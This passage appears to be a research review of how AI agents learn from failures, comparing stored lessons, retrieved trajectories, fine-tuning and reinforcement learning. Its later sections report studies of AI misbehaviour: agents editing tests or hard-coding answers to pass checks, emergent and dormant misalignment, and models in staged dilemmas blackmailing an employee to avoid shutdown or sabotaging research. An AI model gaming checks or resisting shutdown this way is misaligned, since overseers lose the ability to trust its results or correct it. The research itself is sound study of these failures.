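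Even sound insights could mislead agents. One was to check that all the necessary files exist before starting an expensive experiment. An agent that was supposed to train a model properly cited this advice as a reason to do only a short trial run, and failed.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* reached nearly the opposite conclusion about lessons. It tested three open-weight models on three benchmarks, which simulate household tasks, online shopping and elementary science experiments. All the memories came from the same benchmark as the new task. In each of ten rounds, the agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory, then attempted separate test tasks with the memory frozen. The table gives the success rate after the tenth round, averaged over all nine combinations of model and benchmark.

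| Memory | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 40.6% |
| Stored trajectories | 53.5% |
| Stored lessons | 49.0% |
| Both | 49.3% |
| Fresh guidance, then discarded | 59.9% |

On average, models did better with every kind of memory than with none, despite the paper's title. But stored lessons did worse than stored trajectories in seven of the nine combinations, and adding lessons to trajectories usually made results worse. In the weakest case, Llama 4 Scout succeeded on 7.2% of the science tasks with both kinds of memory and on 9.4% with neither.

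In the last version, the harness stores only trajectories and their outcomes. For each new task, it finds similar old ones and either shows the agent the raw records or has a model write guidance from them, as a set of action patterns, a plan, or a list of warnings. It chooses based on the results of past choices on similar tasks, with some random exploration. After the task, it deletes the guidance. This version differs from the others both in discarding its guidance and in choosing what kind to give, so the 59.9% doesn't show the effect of discarding alone.

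### Distance between tasks and the time of writing

The most obvious difference between the two studies is how closely the new tasks resembled the ones that produced the memories. A trajectory from another household task contains details that the agent can reuse, such as the need to pick up an egg before heating it. A trajectory from a machine learning project is mostly irrelevant to an agent repairing a web framework, so only general habits can transfer. On this view, details from past tasks help when the new task is similar and otherwise get in the way.

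This is probably part of the explanation, but not all of it. Ouyang and colleagues also took memories from the same benchmark as the new tasks, yet stored lessons clearly beat stored trajectories. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent completed 48.8% of all WebArena tasks with lessons and 42.1% with trajectories. The quality of the lessons, the kind of task and the number of rounds could all have contributed to the difference between this result and that of *More Memory, Worse Agents*.

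The timing of the lesson also matters. A model that writes it immediately after a failure has to guess which details later tasks will need. If the model waits, it can read the old record and the new task together. It can then keep the detail that this shop's prices depend on weight for the next failing test in the shipping project, and leave it out for a test in an unrelated project.

Kim and colleagues report a result that seems to count against this. When a model rewrote the retrieved memories to suit the new task, the agent did slightly worse than with the original ones. The scores imply a loss of about six tasks out of 290 across three benchmarks. However, the model was rewriting memories that an earlier model call had written, rather than working from the full trajectories. If those memories were insights, as in the main comparison, they might already have lost the useful details. The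 result therefore suggests that adapting a finished lesson doesn't help, but it doesn't show whether writing one later from the original record would.

A team with room to store both could keep the original records permanently and rewrite the lessons as needed. The records are more likely to be worth consulting for the next task in the same project, while a few general lessons seem more useful than old transcripts for tasks far removed from the original work.

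### How a faulty lesson can return after deletion

A stored lesson can also affect the evidence for later lessons. *More Memory, Worse Agents* calls the resulting loop "error reproduction". Suppose that after the first shipping failure, a model sees only that the tests passed and writes a faulty lesson: "When a price test fails, the expected value is out of date, so update it." The loop would then run as follows:

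1. The harness retrieves this lesson when another price test fails.
2. The agent follows it and changes the expected value. The tests pass, and the harness saves the trajectory as a success.
3. A model reads several such trajectories to find out what successful runs have in common. It sees that they all updated the expected value and writes the same lesson again, perhaps in different words.
4. Somebody notices the original lesson and deletes it. The newer version is still in the store, and so are the trajectories that would produce it a third time.

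To stop the loop, the team has to delete the lesson and either correct the label on the old trajectories or remove them. Programs that maintain a memory store often delete only the lesson.

The researchers express the risk as a product of three probabilities. When a model writes a new lesson, *q* is the chance that the records it reads include a run made with a bad lesson in the context. α is the chance that the new lesson is then bad too, and η is the chance that the harness stores it. The chance that all three happen is *q*αη, which is 18% if *q* is 0.5, α is 0.4 and η is 0.9. A filter that rejects bad lessons lowers η, and discarding all guidance after use makes it zero. But temporary guidance can still influence the trajectories that the harness keeps, so discarding it doesn't fully prevent bad lessons from leading to more bad lessons.

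The evidence that the loop occurs is weak. The researchers flagged a lesson as bad if test runs that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than runs that didn't. They then traced each lesson's ancestors, meaning the earlier lessons that were in context when the agent produced the records behind it. In most of the six combinations of model and benchmark, lessons with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points.

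A lesson might be flagged only because the harness retrieves it for hard tasks, and later lessons about those tasks would then be flagged too. The researchers say their audit can't establish cause. The same model might also repeatedly draw the same wrong conclusion from new evidence. The faulty lesson about page limits described earlier came independently from many past runs. In that case, deleting every descendant of the first faulty lesson wouldn't help for long.

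The comparison between keeping and discarding guidance is more direct. In both versions, a model could write guidance for the current task. The harness then deleted the guidance in one version and stored it for later retrieval in the other.

| Model and benchmark | Guidance discarded | Guidance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, household tasks | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
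| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding the guidance worked better than keeping it in all four cases, and much better for the weaker model. On household tasks, Llama 4 Scout did slightly worse when the guidance was kept than with no memory (29.3%). These results show that keeping the guidance hurt performance, but they don't identify the cause.

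Two smaller experiments help narrow down the reasons. In the first, GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of lessons on the same topics, one correct and one with a deliberate error. Qwen3-Coder-Next then attempted 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. It succeeded on 23% without lessons, 40% with the correct ones (about five more tasks) and 20% with the faulty ones (about one fewer). So general lessons can be very useful when they are right, and the immediate harm from wrong ones was hardly visible in this small sample.

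In the second experiment, GPT-5.5 checked each new lesson before the harness stored it. This raised the success rate of the version with stored lessons from 38.7% to 46.0% on the shopping tasks. But when the researchers added the approved lessons to the version that writes fresh guidance, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. The added lessons stayed fixed throughout, so new lessons inheriting old errors can't explain the fall. Perhaps even reasonable lessons distract the agent or conflict with advice written for the current task. If so, the risk of repeating old errors is at most one of several reasons to be careful about storing lessons.

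### Do the errors stop?

Like the studies of worked examples, these results measure how often agents succeed, not how often they repeat a particular mistake.

In *DeepEdu-F*, 115 of 142 failures had a related failure later despite the stored lessons. This looks more like a recurrence rate, but it depends on what counts as related. After each failure, a model wrote a description of the error and a diagnosis of its cause. A second program turned each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers counted two failures as related if the cosine similarity between their lists was above 0.8, where 1 means the lists point in exactly the same direction.

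This measures whether two diagnoses read alike. All the tasks were financial calculations and one model wrote all the diagnoses, so many may have been similar because they shared a subject and a style. "Used the wrong formula for the profit margin" and "used the wrong formula for the interest rate" might pass the threshold without describing the same mistake. The measure would also miss a repeated mistake if the model diagnosed it differently the second time. The researchers don't report how often people would agree with the 0.8 threshold, or how many unrelated pairs would pass it.

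Even so, some of the recurrence looks substantial. Seventy-three of the failures had at least five later related failures, and 17 had at least 20. But the lack of a comparison run without lessons is a bigger problem than the threshold.

A second result from the same paper shows that accuracy can fall sharply when a store of lessons only grows. An agent built on a 4-billion-parameter model spent 1,000 training steps labelling figures in financial reports. After each step, a model could add lessons but not change or remove any, and the agent always received the entire list. Accuracy peaked at 56.95% after 150 steps. By the end, the list had 919 entries and about 147,000 tokens, and accuracy had fallen to 6.85%.

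Most of this collapse came from the agent failing to give an answer that the program could extract, not from old errors returning. This happened in 72% of the final validation samples, up from 18% at the peak. The small model could evidently no longer follow its basic instructions among so many lessons. A harness that retrieves three or five relevant items avoids this problem, and a stronger model would probably tolerate a longer list.

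The agent did better when the model could edit its list of lessons, not just add to it. With an add-only list, the agent averaged 61.8% on two financial tests. When the model could also merge overlapping lessons, the average was 69.0%, but when it could add, revise, merge and delete all at once, the average was 64.0%. These are single runs, so some of the differences could be chance.

The researchers also tried giving old failure records to the model that writes the lessons, while the agent doing the task still saw only the lessons. The harness kept a record only if an external check had confirmed the error, and retrieved up to five related records when a new failure occurred. This raised the average from 61.8% to 67.95%, and to 70.1% when the lesson writer could also edit the list of lessons freely. This seems a good use of raw failure records, because the lesson writer can see that a mistake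 has happened before and that the previous correction didn't work, while the agent isn't shown the old failed actions, which it might copy.

### Agents that know the strategy but don't use it

Even a correct lesson, retrieved at the right time, may not change what an agent does. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (Guo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) studied this with three games in which the obvious move is often a mistake. In Othello, for example, beginners often try to flip as many discs as possible, which can leave them with few good moves later. The other two were Four in a Row and CircleCat, a game in which the player places walls to stop a cat from escaping.

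For each game, the researchers identified the positions where the obvious move was much worse than the best one. They then measured

trap avoidance = (trap positions where the player chose something better than the obvious move) / (all trap positions)

One minus this figure is close to a recurrence rate for a known error, although it also counts a player as failing for choosing a different move that was no better than the obvious one.

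Four agents, including the one by Ouyang and colleagues, each played 128 episodes using a different method of learning from experience. They sometimes improved for a while, but the gains were erratic and often disappeared. The 32 human participants improved more steadily, although many played only about a dozen games. Between their first three games and their last three, 11 of 12 people got better at the critical positions in Four in a Row, and 10 of 11 did in Othello.

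The agents' records show that they often worked out the right strategy but failed to apply it. They stored advice such as checking for threats, keeping future moves open and blocking the cat's shortest path. In some cases an agent correctly stated that it had to block a line but miscalculated where its piece would land. In others it didn't use the advice to rule out any moves. Guo and colleagues conclude that the agents learned the vocabulary of strategy more readily than the procedures needed to apply it. They based this on reading selected games. The study also compares the agents with people, not with agents that had no memory, so the stored advice may have helped a little.

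If an agent ignores good advice, the harness can enforce it, for example by making the agent list the opponent's threats before it moves. But if the agent can't work out where a piece will land, it needs a better model or a tool that does the calculation.

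## Does training on failures work better than putting them in the context?

In experiments where both methods use roughly the same material, training on failures doesn't work better overall than putting them in the context. Training works best for patterns that recur in much the same form, while the context works better when the right action depends on the situation. A correction in the weights needs no retrieval and is present in every session, so fine-tuning seems a natural remedy for an agent that doesn't act on good advice in its context. But training on failures can also teach a model the bad behaviour, sometimes far more broadly than it appeared in the training data.

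### By rule or by resemblance

A learner can generalize from past cases to a new one by rule, finding the feature that explains the past cases and using only that. It can also generalize by resemblance, comparing the new case with the stored ones on every feature.

Suppose an agent's three records show that editing a test was wrong in both the shipping project and the tax project, while editing ordinary code was right in the tax project. It must now decide whether to edit ordinary code in the shipping project. If it infers a rule from the records, it should go ahead, because the kind of file explains all three. If it only judges how closely the new case resembles each record, it could go either way, because the case shares its project with a bad edit and its kind of file with a good one.

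Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) used a test with this structure in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on artificial data. When the models had learned the three known combinations in training, they classified the fourth by rule. When the combinations appeared only in the context, the models chose the two labels equally often, as a learner relying only on resemblance would.

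Chan and colleagues' result gives a reason to expect models to generalise differently from training than from context, and it seems to favour training when you want a model to learn a rule. It doesn't settle which is better for current models, though. A model with 70 billion parameters that had learned from ordinary text also generalised partly by rule from examples in its context, while one with a billion parameters relied almost entirely on similarity to the examples. The study didn't test what the larger model would have learned from the same cases in training.

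### The same facts in two places

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, the same invented facts either in its context or as fine-tuning data. They then tested it on conclusions that follow from those facts but weren't stated.

The difference was largest for reversals. The model was given sentences that named a fictional celebrity and then described them, for instance as the director of a certain film. It then had to pick the name that fitted a description. It was nearly always right with the sentences in its context and nearly always wrong after fine-tuning on them. The fine-tuned model did worse than guessing because it chose other names that it had been trained to write after a description. Putting the information in the context also worked much better for syllogisms,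 such as concluding that all troff are yomp from the premises that all troff are glon and all glon are yomp.

Fine-tuning worked better when the facts were connected. In one test, 2,200 short articles described 110 categories of animals and objects under nonsense names. The fine-tuned model got some reversals right, perhaps because other facts supported the same answer. If a model has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, knowing about the wings makes it easier to conclude that eagles are birds. Putting the articles in the context still had a moderate advantage overall, but it helped very little with categories that had only one fact in the data.

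Lampinen and colleagues also found a way to improve fine-tuning. Before training, a model reads the data in its context and writes out what follows from it, rephrasing and reversing single sentences and drawing conclusions that link one document to the others. Fine-tuning on the original data plus these additions often worked as well as putting the data in the context, or better. For the shipping error, a developer could have a model work out that loosening a data-quality check is the same mistake, and then add that case to the training data.

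These experiments mostly tested how models learn facts rather than habits. In a preliminary experiment with an invented mathematical procedure, putting examples in the context also worked better than training on them, especially when there were few examples.

In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) got a result more favourable to fine-tuning. They used artificial languages, in which a small grammar generates strings of symbols. They gave each of 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, up to 1,024 strings as training data or in its context. They then tested whether the model gave new grammatical strings a higher probability than ungrammatical ones, including near misses with a few symbols changed.

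On new strings from the same language, fine-tuning worked better than in-context learning for most models, though the gap was small for some. On other languages the two methods did equally well, and both worked only when the new language was similar to the original. After fine-tuning, all the models performed about equally well, while the results of in-context learning varied a lot between models and depended on which symbols the language used.

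Ghosh and colleagues blame some earlier disagreements on unfair comparisons, such as giving the methods different numbers of examples or fine-tuning for only one pass. They allowed up to 50 passes and used the best setting for each method. The tasks also differ. Every string illustrates the grammar, so a model can learn it through repetition, whereas a reversal requires the model to use a fact in a way it never practised. Learning not to edit expected values in a thousand similar projects is more like learning a grammar, but recognising the same mistake in a data-quality check is more like drawing an inference.

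### One robot arm and one store of experience

*Externalise the Memory* (Tu, 2026) provides the most direct comparison for an agent's own failures. A model with 31 billion parameters controls a simulated robot arm, which must come within 5 cm of a cube. After each attempt, the model writes a short account of how it went. When a new attempt begins, the harness retrieves accounts of similar attempts, each with its opening camera image. The model succeeded in about 49% of attempts with this memory and 22% without it.

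Tu then trained four copies of the model on the attempts made with memory. Training changed only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to each copy. All four copies learned from the same 2,791 rounds, each made up of one decision and the movement that follows. They differed in the text they learned to write before each action, which could include the gist of the retrieved lessons, the model's reasoning, both or neither. Each copy made 100 attempts without retrieval and 100 with it.

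| Weights | Successes without retrieval | Successes with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22 | 48 |
| Trained on actions only | 25 | 53 |
| Trained on reasoning and actions | 15 | 49 |
| Trained on lessons and actions | 19 | 55 |
| Trained on lessons, reasoning and actions | 26 | 53 |

Adding lessons and reasoning to the training data improved results by one point over training on actions alone. Retrieving the lessons into the context improved the copy trained on reasoning and actions by 34 points without changing its weights, and the other copies by 27 to 36 points. Tu had not preregistered the 34-point comparison as a main test. The comparison Tu did preregister, between the copy trained on everything and the one with retrieval, also favoured retrieval, by 23 points.

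The one-point gain measures only the effect of the extra text, because the control had also learned from actions that the model chose with the help of memory. There is no clear sign that any of the training helped. The trained copies succeeded 15 to 26 times, while the original model succeeded 22 times without memory in a separate run with different starting positions. The study was also too small to rule out a gain of up to 13 points from the extra text, so Tu withdraws the claim that training on this text works but does not say the claim is false.

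According to Tu, training taught the model the average correction, while retrieval supplied the one each situation needed. Suppose half the attempts need a correction of 12 cm and half need none. A model that always corrects by the average, 6 cm, misses by 6 cm every time.

The arm's first moves fit this account. Without memory, the model's first target lay an average of 10.6 cm to one side of the arm's starting position. With memory, the average was 7.1 cm, and these attempts supplied the training data. The four trained copies averaged 7.1 to 8.2 cm, including the two whose training text contained no lessons. With retrieval, the average fell to 3.2 cm and the moves varied more from one attempt to the next. Tu also found that first moves correlated with the correction each attempt needed in every version with retrieval (0.29 to 0.49) but in none of the trained copies without it, which suggests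 the extra variation was not just noise.

A network's weights can make its output depend on its input in very complicated ways, given enough data and capacity, so Tu goes too far in suggesting that weights can only approximate such a correction with a constant. This experiment used only small adapters, a single round of training and 992 good rounds to imitate. The copy trained on everything showed some signs of responding to the situation by its third move, although the camera images from earlier moves might explain that.

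Retrieval also supplied a camera image with each lesson, while the training text contained only the gist, and the experiment didn't separate the effects of image and text. On a second, harder reaching task, where the memory contained fewer successes, retrieval raised the success rate only from 14 to 20 out of 100, which could easily be chance.

### What belongs in the weights

Tu cites a study in which lessons worked slightly better in the weights than in the context. In *Not All Experience Belongs in the Weights*, Wu, Ding and Huang (2026) studied agents that operate phone apps by looking at the screen. They split each agent's past runs into four kinds of item, put the same items into either the context or the weights, and compared success on new tasks. The table shows results from a simulated phone, averaged over three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

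| Kind of item | Recurrence | Dependence on the situation | Success with weights minus success with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where a button or field is on a screen | 0.39 | 0.10 | +4.9 points |
| A failed action and the one that later worked ("lesson") | 0.45 | 0.53 | +1.5 points |
| A condition that must hold before an action works | 0.32 | 0.56 | −4.1 points |
| A short sequence of steps | 0.05 | 0.66 | −4.2 points |

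Recurrence here means how often an item comes up in unrelated tasks in the same app. Dependence on the situation measures how much less consistent the item becomes when two screens match only loosely. The researchers fitted a formula to the two measures:

score = 11.29 × recurrence − 5.73 × dependence on the situation − 1.28

A positive score means the item belongs in the weights. Lessons score about 0.7 and conditions about −0.9, so both are close to the boundary at zero.

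The formula picked the better place, weights or context, in all 24 combinations of item, model and test environment, each time with the tested model left out of the fitting. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because the same four kinds of item appear in every combination, and a straight line can easily separate two pairs of points. Other results support the formula better. Lessons that recurred often did 2.5 points better in the weights, while those that recurred less did 1.8 points better in the context. Training on eight copies of each sequence of steps, which imitates more frequent recurrence, removed most of the context's advantage for the less frequent lessons.

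The advantage for lessons is small, and in half of the six combinations of model and environment it could be zero. Wu and colleagues also use the word "lesson" differently from Tu. Their lessons are closer to failure records with a repair attached, while Tu's are written accounts of whole attempts. Both Tu and Wu and colleagues agree that advice that depends heavily on the situation is better put in the context.

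Sorting the items worked better than putting them all in one place. On the simulated phone, the agents succeeded in 19% of tasks with no past experience, about 28% with all the items in either place, and 33% with each kind of item placed according to the formula. Fine-tuning on whole successful runs reached only 20%.

Corrections trained into a model's weights can also be hard to update. The researchers trained agents on one version of some apps, then gave them notes about a newer version. The outdated training alone lowered success by 8.4 points. Agents with both the outdated training and correct notes scored 2.7 to 12.7 points lower than agents with only the notes. Switching to a new model causes a similar problem. Step sequences from an 8-billion-parameter model helped a 32-billion-parameter model when it read them as notes (+3.2 points), but hurt when it was trained on them (−1.4 points).

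### Ways to train on a failure

The simplest method is to train the model to imitate corrected versions of its failed runs, but the source of the corrections matters. When Wu and colleagues trained a model on step sequences from another family of models, its success fell by 7.5 points, whereas training on its own sequences raised it by 0.9 points. Putting the other family's sequences in the context as notes raised success by 3.6 points.

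Imitation shows the model what to do but never shows it the mistake. Preference training uses both. The data contain a good and a bad output for the same situation, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), the version that Wu and colleagues used for lessons, tries to increase this margin:

margin = log [p(good) / p₀(good)] − log [p(bad) / p₀(bad)]

Here p is the probability that the model gives an output during training, and p₀ is the probability it gave before. The margin grows if the good output becomes more likely or the bad one less likely. It also grows if both become less likely but the bad one falls further. The formula doesn't control where the lost probability goes. If the only bad output in the data is the edited test, some of its probability could move to hard-coding the answer, so the developer should include that as a bad output too.

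KTO is a training method that uses single outputs labelled good or bad, rather than pairs. It makes the good outputs more likely and the bad ones less likely. Tu first trained the model to imitate 992 rounds in which the arm made progress, then applied KTO to those rounds and 1,799 bad ones. Every trained copy went through both stages, so we can't tell from the study whether the bad rounds helped.

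### Reinforcement needs a success

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own failures and successes, so nobody has to write the corrections. But the model has to find the right action at least occasionally. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measured how often it must do so.

They trained very small language models, most with 10.7 million parameters, on millions of text puzzles. In one, a key usually opens a chest, but it fails 20% of the time by bad luck. Sometimes the lock has changed, and then only a hammer works. If v is the chance that the lock changed, the chance after k failures of the key is

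v / (v + (1 − v) × 0.2ᵏ)

When v is 5%, this comes to 21% after one failure and 57% after two. The best strategy is to try the key twice and then use the hammer.

The models then learned by reinforcement from groups of attempts at the same puzzle. Training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, so the model learns nothing from a group in which all attempts fail or all succeed. A group teaches the model to use the hammer only if at least one attempt uses it and succeeds.

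When the original data showed the hammer fairly often, reinforcement improved the models' timing. After one failure, their preference for the hammer fell from 22% to 10%, and after two it rose from 56% to 77%. These small models learned from training alone to act on the evidence available to them. This is another reason to doubt that weights can hold only an average correction.

When at most 1 in 232 decisions in the training data showed the switch from the key to the hammer, none of 90 training runs learned it. Reinforcement kept rewarding the key, which cut the model's already small chance of trying the hammer by a quarter to a half.

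Before training, the researchers could predict whether a run would learn the switch from one number:

expected successful groups = sum over all groups of [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ]

In this formula, p is the chance that a single attempt uses the hammer and wins, and N is the number of attempts in a group. A run had a 10% chance of learning with 10 expected successful groups, a 50% chance with about 35, and a 90% chance with 80. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned with the original amount.

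Suppose a coding agent repairs the shipping function properly in one attempt in a thousand and otherwise fails. With groups of 16, about 1.6% of groups contain a proper repair, so it would take about 2,200 groups to expect 35 that do. The 2,200 is only an illustration, because the threshold of 35 changed with the learning rate, model size and other settings. Fine-tuning on a few demonstrations first might help a lot, by making the agent try the repair more often. If changing the test also earns the reward, more attempts won't help, because the reward doesn't favor the repair.

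Runs that did learn to switch usually learned it as a general habit. Of 210 runs, 138 did not learn to switch for any of the nine puzzle rules tested, 53 learned to for all nine, and 19 learned to for some. One run learned to switch for a rule even though it had never tried the alternative on that rule during training. Reinforcement can therefore produce a correction that applies well beyond the cases in which it was learned, at least in a setting this simple.

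### When bad behaviour spreads

Broad generalisation is dangerous when the training data contain the wrong behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they fine-tuned a model on examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. Afterwards the model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

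It doesn't happen to every model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They also point out that the 20% rate first reported came from eight questions that the original researchers had selected to show interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

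The misalignment also appeared late in training. In the open-model runs that developed it, the models had learned an average of 93% of the narrow task before the researchers could detect any broader harm. Stopping early therefore looks like a precaution that gives up little of the task, but a developer has to test for misalignment during training to know when to stop, and the test could miss a small effect.

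Bad examples in the context can have a similar effect. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which examples of bad medical or security advice led to misaligned answers 2% to 17% of the time, while examples of insecure code had no effect. A new session removes the examples, but their influence persists if the model was trained on them.

The behaviour in the shipping example can also spread to other situations. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. The model could pass by hard-coding the expected answers or by ending the program before the tests ran. When it learned these tricks, it also became more likely to misbehave in unrelated scenarios, such as by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. There was no such increase in runs where the model never learned the tricks. These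 results confirmed an earlier Anthropic finding in an independently built environment.

So a reward that accepts edited tests may cause problems beyond that one error, and so could fine-tuning on old transcripts if nobody removes the bad edits. These experiments rewarded the bad behaviour or had the model imitate it, so they don't show whether preference training or KTO, which make bad outputs less likely, carries the same risk.

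### Asking for the bad behaviour

Developers can't always remove every bad example from the training data. With a technique called inoculation prompting, they leave the examples in but change the training prompts to explicitly request the bad behaviour. When people later use the model without that request, it ideally doesn't show the behaviour.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. Normally the model would pick up both habits. When each training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English after training, though still often in capitals.

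This probably works because requesting an output makes it less surprising to the model. If the prompt already makes Spanish probable, training does less to make the model speak Spanish everywhere. The prompt has to describe the behaviour for this to work, and similar prompts that left it out had little effect.

Tan and colleagues also used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" while training on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. The prompt greatly reduced broad misalignment in all three cases. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, GPT-4.1-mini's rate of broad misalignment fell from about 20% to about 3%. But the models still learned the narrow habits in the data, such as writing insecure code, so an inoculation aimed at general malice doesn't fix the original error.

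A more specific prompt can reduce how much a model learns to cheat from examples of cheating. In *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on programming solutions that hard-coded the answer to a visible test. When each training prompt asked for code that would pass that test and fail on other inputs, the model later hard-coded less and solved more problems correctly under a normal prompt than it did when trained without that request. With two of the four prompts tested, it did better than before training, although every training example was a hack. It had presumably learned to write proper Python and follow the format without learning to cheat.

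Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the prompt that best brings out the bad behaviour before training. In four of five cases, prompts that brought it out more strongly also inoculated better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The method can still be brittle. In an experiment on models that agree with users too readily, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if…" made the prompt much less effective.

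Replications with reinforcement learning have given mixed results. Inoculation worked well for Jose and Stastny. Their model still learned to cheat on the tests, but elsewhere it behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit, and the prompt that asked for cheating had the highest average rate of misalignment. However, rates were low on all but one of their misalignment tests and the error bars were wide, so they agree that the result doesn't show much.

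Jose and Stastny also tried inoculating a model through its weights, by first training it on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating on tests as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of cheating, even when challenged. But after reinforcement learning taught it to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that hadn't been trained on the documents. Its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. A similar message in the prompt during training had prevented the problem. The researchers suggest that the documents could create a new association but couldn't override the model's existing one between cheating and bad character.

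Inoculation can also leave the behaviour dormant. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for them. When they reused that prompt after training, 11.6% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned if it had trained on its own outputs, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. Prompts with similar wording but a harmless or opposite meaning had no effect on the model trained on its own outputs. In another experiment, though, where the inoculation prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character, telling it never to do so could trigger the unwanted persona.

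The size of this problem varies between models. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) repeated the trivia experiment with Qwen3-32B and found only 3 misaligned answers out of 721. The original study had also reported a low rate for this model.

Mixing in good examples can hide misalignment in the same way. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation looked almost entirely safe on ordinary questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when Dubiński and colleagues asked it to format them like code. Training on 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code worked much better, with only 0.41% of code-formatted answers misaligned. A developer who has trained a coding agent on transcripts with edited tests should therefore check it on prompts that resemble those transcripts, and also on prompts that tell it not to edit tests.

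## In training, do demonstrations or the reasons behind them generalise further?

Any set of demonstrations fits many principles. Suppose a developer fine-tunes an agent on several hundred transcripts in which a test fails and the agent repairs the code. The transcripts fit the principle that software should work for the people who use it, but they fit "never touch a file in the test folder" and "if the code and the test disagree, trust the test" equally well. These principles all lead to the same behaviour in the training cases, so the training doesn't settle what the agent will do when a test is wrong, or when the failing check is a data-quality filter rather than a test.

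A developer can narrow the possibilities by training on reasons as well as behaviour. In most experiments that compare training with and without reasons, adding them makes good behaviour generalise further, sometimes much further. But the versions compared usually differ in other ways too, and more detailed rules can have some of the same effect.

### The same examples, different values

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset of human preferences. A user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and a model gives two replies, both asking for clarification. The annotator preferred the longer reply, and their written explanation was mostly about tone. The shorter reply asked the user to rephrase "in English", which seemed dismissive. A model that learns only from the choice could learn to avoid a dismissive tone, or it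 could learn to give fuller answers.

The documents a model is trained on before fine-tuning can affect what it learns from the fine-tuning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) wrote two model specs that give different reasons for the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The reason is a preference for affordable things in one spec and for American things in the other. The researchers generated documents discussing each spec and trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats about cheese.

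One of the two copies came to prefer cheaper and more accessible options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not on the chats about cheese showed these values less strongly. Li and colleagues call the extra stage midtraining because it comes between a model's original training and its fine-tuning.

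This result seems to depend a lot on the model. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment as closely as they could on six models. They wanted to know whether the documents changed what the models learned from the chats, since documents praising American products might make a model more pro-American on their own. For each value, they calculated

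interaction = (documents and chats) − (chats only) − (documents only) + (neither)

where each term is how strongly the model shows the value. A positive result means that the documents and chats together did more than the sum of their separate effects. Of the 12 combinations of model and value, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five could have been zero. Llama showed the strongest interaction for pro-American values and none for affordability. Each figure comes from a single training run, so documents can steer what a model learns from ambiguous examples, but apparently not reliably in models of this size.

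### Refusals with and without reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, worked on a failure that Anthropic had reported in 2025. Models from several companies, including Anthropic, sometimes committed harmful acts in staged dilemmas. In one, an AI agent reads company emails and learns that an employee who is about to shut it down is having an affair. Some models blackmailed the employee. Other dilemmas tempted the agent to sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

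The researchers mostly blame a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools, so it didn't cover an agent acting on its own. In unfamiliar situations, the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned about AIs from ordinary text, including science fiction. In one dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was named Claude than when it had a different name.

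The researchers first tried training on dilemmas very similar to those in the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of these, and the researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did nothing harmful. Surprisingly, this lowered the average rate of harmful acts only from 22% to 15%.

The researchers then generated the responses with an extra paragraph in the system prompt. In the best version, this paragraph described an AI that opposes deception, objects openly to unjust rules and leaves final decisions to humans. They removed the paragraph before training, which makes this a form of context distillation. As in the earlier transcripts, the AI refused to do harm, but it gave more of its ethical reasons.

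In one transcript made without the paragraph, an AI that assesses damaged ships refuses to sabotage a rival system, but mostly discusses ship safety and repair delays. In another, made with the paragraph, an AI refuses to falsify performance data, explains that this would be deceptive, and plans to challenge an unfair performance measure through proper channels. Training on responses made with the paragraph lowered the rate of harmful acts to about 3%.

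| Data used to train Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount | Rate of harmful acts |
|---|---|---|
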